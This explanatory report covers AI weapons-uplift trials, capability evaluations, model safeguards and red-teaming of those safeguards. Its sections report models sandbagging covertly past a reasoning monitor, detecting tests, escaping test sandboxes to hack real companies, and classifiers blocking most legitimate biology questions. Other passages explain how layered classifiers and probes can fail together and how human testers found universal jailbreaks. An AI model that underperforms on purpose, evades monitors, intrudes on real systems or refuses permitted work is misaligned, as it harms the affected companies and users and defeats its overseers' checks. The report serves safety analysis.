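Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The trial can't show that the models were useless, because with so few successes, the results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

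The trial found signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with models. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose that pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

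The models were least useful when participants needed exact answers. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a trial should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold as an example. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring, because it shows that a fivefold uplift for these novices is very unlikely. But if many people might try to make a weapon, even doubling their chances of success would be serious, and the trial can't rule that out.

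A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found much larger effects on computer-based tasks. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and universities gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with several models and working with web search alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each usually did one coding task, either with models or with web search alone.

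Novices' overall accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them. The study's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% with web search and 28% with models, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that a novice with a chatbot is as good as a virologist.

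The exception was a long virology problem, on which the two groups did about equally well (58% without models and 53% with them). The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. If so, models help partly by leading people to the right source, which matters less to an attacker who already has it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Many novices evidently didn't know when to trust a correct answer. Such a trial therefore measures people's skill with models as well as the models' abilities, and that skill may improve with practice.

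Nearly 90% of participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, but this goes too far because the participants were answering test questions that could serve good or bad purposes, not pursuing an openly harmful project over weeks.

The two studies used models from about the same period, so they differ mostly in the tasks participants did. Models helped novices a lot with answering questions on a screen but, as far as anyone could detect, only a little with hands-on work with cells and liquids.

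### Why the trials don't cover experts or newer models

Neither trial included the kind of well-resourced team described in Anthropic's higher weapons threshold. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have gained little because they couldn't recognise wrong answers or think of the right follow-up questions. A team of experienced biologists could do both, so it might gain more, but it might also gain less because it already knows most of the information the models would provide. These trials don't show which effect is larger, so developers can't use them to determine how much a model would help an expert team.

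The models have also changed since the laboratory trial, in which most participants' work took place before GPT-5 became available to them on 7 August 2025. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 28% on a virology test with the help of the models of that time. SecureBio found that Astra alone scored 58% on the same test, excluding questions it refused. A trial of earlier models can't rule out that Astra would double people's success in a laboratory, though the test scores don't show that it would.

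A trial that takes months to plan and run will usually be out of date by the time it is published. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from a new model's scores on question sets, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would be much faster, but the laboratory trial shows that such predictions are difficult. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of people without models and 27% with them to complete the central tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the expected advantage from using models did not appear.

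### Why measured ability can be too low

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound. A different prompt, extra training, better tools or a longer run might bring out abilities that its testers missed. In the browser attack, for example, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A well-resourced attacker can afford longer runs and can pay people to find the prompts and tools that work best.

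The same problem affects trials with people. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a photograph, although many of their problems were visible. Participants had four hours of training in using models, which was probably too little for the trial to show what a practised user could achieve.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Testers look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found remarks about being tested in 41% of Astra's test runs, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure for Astra rose to 51% at maximum reasoning effort. The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of detecting evaluations, according to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra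 and Sol* (2026).

Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage, not dangerous knowledge. It concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, partly because Astra so often suspected it was being tested. Capability tests have a similar weakness if a model does worse when it suspects a test. Astra may also have suspected tests more often than its written output showed, since a model can notice a test without writing that down.

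A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it would catch this by telling Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Astra's score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told Astra to also hide what it was doing, and had an automated monitor read its reasoning. The monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors under the same instructions, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's, and none on a programming test.

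OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and OpenAI did not report Astra underperforming on its own initiative in the tests behind its safety ratings. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra without telling it to evade the monitor, the monitor worked about as well as before on the multiple-choice test.

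Still, a hidden drop of that size could change a rating. If Astra had lost the same 16 points on the questions about unpublished procedures, its unadjusted score would have fallen from 48% to 32%, below the 36% threshold. The virology score would have stayed above its threshold.

These problems weaken conclusions that a model lacks an ability, such as OpenAI's judgment that Astra is below Critical in biology, or Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts. Developers should rely less on such conclusions the closer a model comes to the threshold. The problems don't cast doubt on a success like the browser attack, because a model can't fake a working break-in by holding back.

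### When a test gets out

Hacking tests are dangerous because testers remove the safeguards from a capable model and tell it to break into computer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment while working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

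Shortly after that disclosure, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to TechSpot, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

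Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that faulty isolation doesn't explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. If a test needs a real connection, the testers have to control what the model does with it.

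These incidents suggest that, besides hiding its abilities when it suspects a test, a model may attack a real company because it wrongly believes everything around it is simulated. Telling a model that nothing is real is therefore a poor substitute for cutting off its access to real systems.

Clearer instructions help keep models from attacking targets outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking test where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. That is a large improvement, but developers run a great many of these tests. If all 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed had been as tempting as the Institute's test, a rate of 2 in 500 would have produced more than 500 attacks.

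After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It tightened the isolation of its systems and their network connections, and its monitors can now alert staff, who can stop a run. It also uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline and does not let the model install software during a test. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents independently, at first for eight weeks. METR has access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

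Stricter isolation limits what a test can measure, because testers can't see everything a model would do online if it can't reach the internet. Isolation also doesn't deal with the attacks that a successful test produces. When Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, it produced working attacks on software that people use every day. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the products' names because some systems might still be vulnerable.

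## Building the layers that the tests attack

Capability tests like Astra's show that a model could do serious harm, but millions of people want to use it for harmless work. Developers therefore put several safeguards around the model, so that if an attack gets past one, another may stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but few holes should go all the way through the stack.

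### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a pharmacy student asks how a snake's venom lowers blood pressure. The question is reasonable, since research on snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but it is also about how a poison works. The layers described here come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, and a particular product may lack some of them or run them in a different order.

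Even before the student asks a question, the student's account affects how strict the safeguards will be, so two people can type the same words and get different answers. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky hacking requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic relaxes some filters for customers it has vetted.

Next, a classifier checks the question. If it blocks the question, the model never writes an answer. But a harmful request can look innocent on its own, and this classifier runs before the model answers, so it can't use the answer to detect harm.

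The question then reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers typically show the model examples of such requests paired with refusals and reward it for refusing new ones. They also need examples of harmless questions that sound alarming, or the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions venom. This training has improved. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

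While the model writes its answer, a probe can check the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of the numbers inside the model by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already computed those numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion.

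Another classifier reads the answer as it appears and estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a limit, the system cuts the answer off. It has to do this immediately because it can't take back text the user has already seen. During one of Sharma and colleagues' exercises, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

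Fable 5 adds a fallback. When one of its biology classifiers fires, the system sends the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at the launch in June 2026, according to the health-industry publisher HLTH (2026), and Opus 5 by August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Toxicology is still one of the subjects that trigger the fallback, so the student would probably get an answer from Opus 5.

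The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive for the user, so the developer can block more requests. But it protects people only if the weaker model can't help much with harmful requests. Each time Anthropic upgrades the weaker model, a blocked attacker may get better help, so that model needs its own capability tests and safeguards.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic published its method for training these classifiers in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list in plain English of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Their example for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. They turned the list into a classifier in four steps:

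1. A helpful-only model wrote requests covering the categories on the list, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The researchers varied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks.
3. A helpful-only model also invented new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
4. The researchers trained the classifiers on all of this, along with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

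When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting and labelling thousands of real ones. But the classifier is likely to miss dangers that the list leaves out.

In automated tests on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, the model refused 14% without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers raised the share of refused requests on Claude's website by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal per 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

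Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than the system these figures describe. Sharma and colleagues therefore showed that one set of classifiers could withstand human attackers and that another could be practical, but not that the same classifiers could do both.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in January 2026 by measuring cost and having people attack the same system. They made three changes. First, they replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question and so can catch an answer that looks innocent out of context. This raised the cost by half. Second, they had a cheap classifier check everything and send only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Finally, they used a probe for the first check. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the expensive classifier,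 and the system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe was hard to train because the researchers had only one label, harmful or harmless, for each whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% on the shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not stop an answer.

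| Anthropic's classifier system | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate filters on input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older classifiers added roughly 24% to the model's running cost, as they did in 2025, the new system adds a little under 1%.

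Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, which they compare with the older system's 0.38% from 2025. The improvement is much smaller against their own version of the older system, which refused only 0.073%, and two of their intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final system's main advantages are its lower cost and its better resistance to attack.

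An overall refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Suppose that one request in a hundred (an invented figure) concerns biology or chemistry, and that all the refusals fall on those requests. An overall rate of 0.05% would then be 5% for biologists and chemists, while programmers would never notice the classifiers. Some of the refusals are also correct, so the rate doesn't count only mistakes.

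### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system blocks a request. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough that a request must look clearly safe to get through. This blocks some requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones. Those requests fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin.

The margin matters most for dual-use requests, which could help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts hacking requests to Fable 5 into four classes:

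| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until it can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
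| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, studying how existing malware works | Allow all, though the margin will catch some by mistake |

Anthropic set a wider margin for hacking on Fable 5 than on earlier models. Its line between high-risk and low-risk requests to find flaws depends on what other companies' models can do, so a request could move from high risk to low risk when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier may also struggle to apply this line, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked for it.

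Anthropic went further in biology, blocking almost all questions when it launched Fable 5. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a result, people who asked about symptoms or a blood test could get answers from the weaker model instead.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and Fable 5 can now answer many more health, teaching and clinical questions. It still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

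The 85% figure measures only false alarms. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that wording leaves open whether it misses more attacks than before. A better classifier can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold on the same classifier reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic credits the improvement to the new classifier telling similar requests apart more accurately. To confirm that this explains the whole improvement, Anthropic would need to publish the share of attacks each version misses.

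The trade-off is harsh because attackers are rare. Imagine a million biology questions, of which 20 come from people planning harm:

| Setting (invented numbers) | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 15 of 20 | 2,000 |
| Wide margin | 19 of 20 | 200,000 |

The wide margin stops four more harmful questions and blocks 198,000 more harmless ones. That would be absurd for a safeguard against homework cheating, but it could be justified if one of the four questions might lead to a pandemic. Even then, blocking a question may not stop a determined attacker, who will rephrase it and try again, but it may make a nurse with an ordinary question give up.

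Safeguards can block little legitimate use on average but a lot in particular fields. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the successors to the two forms of Anthropic's June model, are again the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the gap came from tasks where Fable 5.2's safeguards intervened. A loss of 0.7 points hardly matters to most scientists, but a virologist whose daily work falls inside the blocked area loses far more.

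### Letting verified users through

A company's security staff and a criminal may ask for the same attack code. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed to the attack, which a classifier usually can't determine from the text. Developers therefore verify some users and relax the filters for them.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing to provide access to its Mythos models for organisations that secure critical software, and later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The project helped find more than 100,000 software flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The public models could not easily have provided this benefit, because their safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

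In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its other scheme for security professionals. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes the merged scheme's three levels. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is the highest level. At each higher level, Anthropic blocks less but imposes stricter checks on identity and security.

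Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does a similar job for biologists, and OpenAI's equivalent for defenders is Daybreak Blue. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first, then widen access through Daybreak Blue.

These programmes create a new target. Someone who steals a verified account, or an employee who misuses one, doesn't need a jailbreak for the filters the developer has already relaxed. Suppose 500 organisations each give 20 people access, and one account in a thousand is stolen or misused each year. Attackers would have ten accounts a year with reduced safeguards, however well the public classifiers worked.

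Developers can make account theft harder. When Anthropic exempts users from its classifiers, it examines whether their organisation is legitimate and how well the organisation protects its information. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked login details. Customers with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. These keys let a program use the model without a person logging in, so anyone who copies one may be able to use the account.

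Misuse by an account's rightful owner is harder to prevent. Anthropic has blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Whatever kind of account they had, the case shows why a developer can't tell from scientific credentials what someone intends. A state has a further advantage because it can supply a real laboratory with real staff for the developer to check.

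Vetted users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. But some security customers already had agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing, and they can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2 until a system that monitors data on the customer's own computers is ready. Until then, Anthropic may have less evidence about some of the users with the fewest filters than about any others.

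### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose an attack must get past three layers, and each layer misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, so that beating one layer makes an attack no more likely to beat the next, the share that gets through all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same attacks beat every layer, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% get through. The real figure can be anywhere between the two, and even a small overlap raises it substantially. If one attack in a hundred beats all three layers and the layers fail independently on the rest, about 1.1% get through, eleven times as many as with full independence.

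Safeguard layers are likely to fail together in some cases. Two classifiers trained on the same constitution will probably share its gaps, and verifying an account may switch off several layers at once.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of classifiers and probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe. Combining a classifier with a probe also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the second classifier needed far more compute than the probe. They chose the best weights for combining the scores using the same exchanges on which they measured the result, which makes it look somewhat better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of layer than from adding another of the same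 kind.

Two classifiers in sequence don't always provide two layers of defense. In Anthropic's newer design, the more compute-intensive classifier examines only what the probe forwards, so it never sees an attack that the probe misses. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the classifier misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 11.8%. If both checked everything, either could block, and their failures were independent, the system would miss only 0.2%, but it would use much more compute and raise more false alarms. The newer design works well only if the probe is set to forward nearly everything suspicious.

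Layers can also help when they fail to block an attack, because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack methods that had got past the older classifiers, its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

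To measure how much the layers' failures overlap, testers can record what every layer would have done with each attack, even after one layer has blocked it. Suppose they try 1,000 attacks and two layers each miss 100. If the failures are independent, about 10 attacks should beat both. If 60 do, the second layer is catching only 40% of the attacks that the first one misses, even though it catches 90% of all the attacks. Old attacks aren't enough for this test, because an attacker facing the whole system will look for weaknesses that its layers share, so testers have to look for them too.

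## Attacking the safeguards with human testers

A developer testing its safeguards with human attackers has to choose the attackers and decide what they may see, how long they have, what counts as a successful attack and what happens to the weaknesses they find. These choices matter most when the attackers fail, because the failure may mean that the safeguards are strong, or only that the developer picked the wrong people or gave them too little time.

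### Who attacks

A developer's own staff are the easiest testers to arrange. They can attack a new safeguard on the day a colleague finishes it, and the developer can show them everything. But they may share the assumptions of the people who built the system, and their employer wants to release the system. Contractors bring experience of other companies' models, though a developer may buy only a few days of their time.

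A government team can bring knowledge of weapons that companies lack, and it earns nothing from a release, but it is hard to staff. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 100 employees for all its work in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Employees other than senior leaders could earn at most £145,000, and many had turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. AISI also has no regulatory power, so it can attack an unreleased system only if the developer lets it.

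A public bounty attracts far more people, with more varied ideas, and the developer pays only for successful attacks. Without guaranteed pay, though, a participant who thinks the prize is out of reach may leave after an hour. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its private bounty was so difficult that the company continued it as work paid by the hour, partly to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay suits a search for attacks that take weeks to develop, because testers are paid even if they spend most of that time failing.

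### What the testers can see

An outside tester sees what a customer sees: an answer, a refusal or, after enough suspicious requests, a closed account. The tester has to guess which layer blocked a request and why. The UK institute had a far better view when it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

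- prototypes of safeguards that were not public
- helpful-only models
- OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of switching off some safeguards, and the bans that normally follow repeated violations

The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and it counts dozens of vulnerabilities across its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic that year.

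An outsider would probably have missed many of them. With bans in force, a tester would have had to keep opening new accounts to finish an attack that set off many warnings. Without access to the monitor's reasoning, a tester who got a harmful answer could not have told whether the monitor had overlooked the exchange or flagged it for staff to deal with later.

Some of the most useful findings concerned how OpenAI had assembled its product. The institute found ways for harmful material to get in or out without triggering any moderation, and OpenAI closed them. OpenAI also retrained parts of its classifiers, corrected how it enforced its policies, and used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors.

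Inside access makes a successful attack harder to interpret. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and it set off many warnings in the process. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and led to a ban. That is plausible for an attacker with one account, but because bans were switched off, the institute could not measure how soon a ban would have come or how many new accounts an attacker would have needed. A developer could find out by letting testers develop an attack with inside access, then having them repeat the work against the ordinary product with bans in force.

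OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the institute's access. But a state that had recruited an employee might have some of it, so testing with inside access may be more realistic for a few attackers.

### What counts as a break

In Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find one method for extracting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first had models without safeguards answer the questions and turned those answers into marking schemes. An extracted answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of the answer from a model without safeguards. They called an attack that passed on six or more questions a "high-risk vulnerability".

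Language models graded the answers using a method from Sharma and colleagues. They were instructed to check whether an answer offers concrete steps and uses the right terms in the right context, which should keep an answer from passing just because it is full of alarming words.

These limits leave out some worrying attacks. An attack that extracts five complete answers is not high-risk by this definition, and neither is one that earns 45% of the marks on every question. But the half-marks rule also lets an answer pass with half of the important points missing. Cunningham and colleagues later paid testers 5% extra for each answer that reached 75%.

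Hacking tests need different rules because the model carries out work as well as answering questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote tasks such as exploiting a software flaw, developing ransomware or compromising a target. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. Testers had to get the model through the whole task, so an attack that got it through most of one counted as a failure, even if a skilled hacker could finish the rest by hand.

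Whether a response counts as a safeguard failure also depends on what the developer means to block. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to help even with authorised penetration tests, so a tester who gets that help has broken its safeguards.

### The bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had run bounties on four successors to Sharma and colleagues' prototype, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000.

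| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers reported needing an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system, and 100 hours to find the one against the exchange classifier. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, where the only high-risk break took 30 hours.

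Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by breaks per thousand attempts, and the newest has the lowest rate. But that rate is based on a single break, which is very little evidence. If the newest system were no stronger than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk breaks on average, and about half of such bounties would end with one break or none. If it were no stronger than the oldest system, about 12% would still end that way. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every attempt as an equal and independent chance of success, when most attempts are probably small variations on earlier ones.

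The rules also changed for the last two systems. Cunningham and colleagues raised the top prize, replaced four of the eight questions and let testers practise on the old ones, all of which should have produced better attacks. But they also cut the payment for attacks that worked on fewer questions, so some testers may not have bothered to report an attack that worked on only six of the eight.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the system in the table's third row, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result, based on hundreds of thousands of attempts, did not predict what better-equipped people could do. Testers also found no universal jailbreak for the newest system, but that result comes from the same kind of bounty.

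### Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 9 June, describes several campaigns against the model's hacking safeguards.

| Testers | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two breaks, each on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No breaks |
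| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No breaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | More than a week | One attack on a browser flaw, others on simpler tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |

The largest number, 100,000 attempts, comes from attacks on a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave it the same classifier as Fable 5 but had to train a separate probe for it. Both successful attacks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses.

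Participants in the bounties also had fewer tools than an ordinary paying customer. They could not connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, and also that the private bounty's short duration and checks on participants kept the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself low.

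An outside partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single questions. But the UK institute developed its own attack and got answers to single questions within hours. Safeguards that stop every published jailbreak may therefore still be weak against someone who can invent a new one.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them. The institute's first jailbreak took a few hours, but after about two more days it still could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. It was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

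For a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and its value as evidence depends on how hard and how long people looked.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute often measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found one in every system it had tested. Its trends report compares two systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

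This progress is real but uneven. Davies describes one model whose safeguards took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. The institute also found that some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified, including multi-step tasks. The institute warned against comparing this time with its few hours and two days on Fable 5 to judge whether safeguards are improving again, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks during the short Fable 5 test.

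Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The seven hours don't include the two years his team had already spent building tools and learning what works. A novice would need far longer, as the institute notes, but a well-resourced group could hire people with similar experience.

Such a group also has to find the attack only once. If safeguards improved by another factor of forty, the seven hours would become 280. Four people working full time could still finish in under two weeks if they could divide the work evenly. The fortyfold improvement is therefore a minor obstacle for a funded team, though it is a serious one for someone with a free evening.

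Total hours can also mislead because they don't show how long each person worked. Suppose 500 people each spend two hours on a bounty, while five people on a team each spend 200 hours. Both campaigns total 1,000 hours, but only the team can find an attack that takes one person 30 hours to develop. The universal jailbreaks in Cunningham and colleagues' bounties took about that long or much longer. Anthropic's figure of 1,000 hours of public attacks would be more informative if the company also published how many participants had spent more than, say, 30 hours.

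Patient attackers have an advantage that the number of hours they spend doesn't measure. A group that fails in March can try again in June with a method someone else has published in the meantime. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improved.

### What happens to the findings

Developers normally fix the weaknesses that testers report, and they need to test each fix. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, addresses it and tests again. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, in case an old weakness had returned. OpenAI said it tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release, and that testing included human experts and outside testers.

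When a lab fixes its safeguards shortly before launch, outside testers may not have time to check the fix. The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute broke them, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour result therefore applies to the system before those updates, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the released system was stronger.

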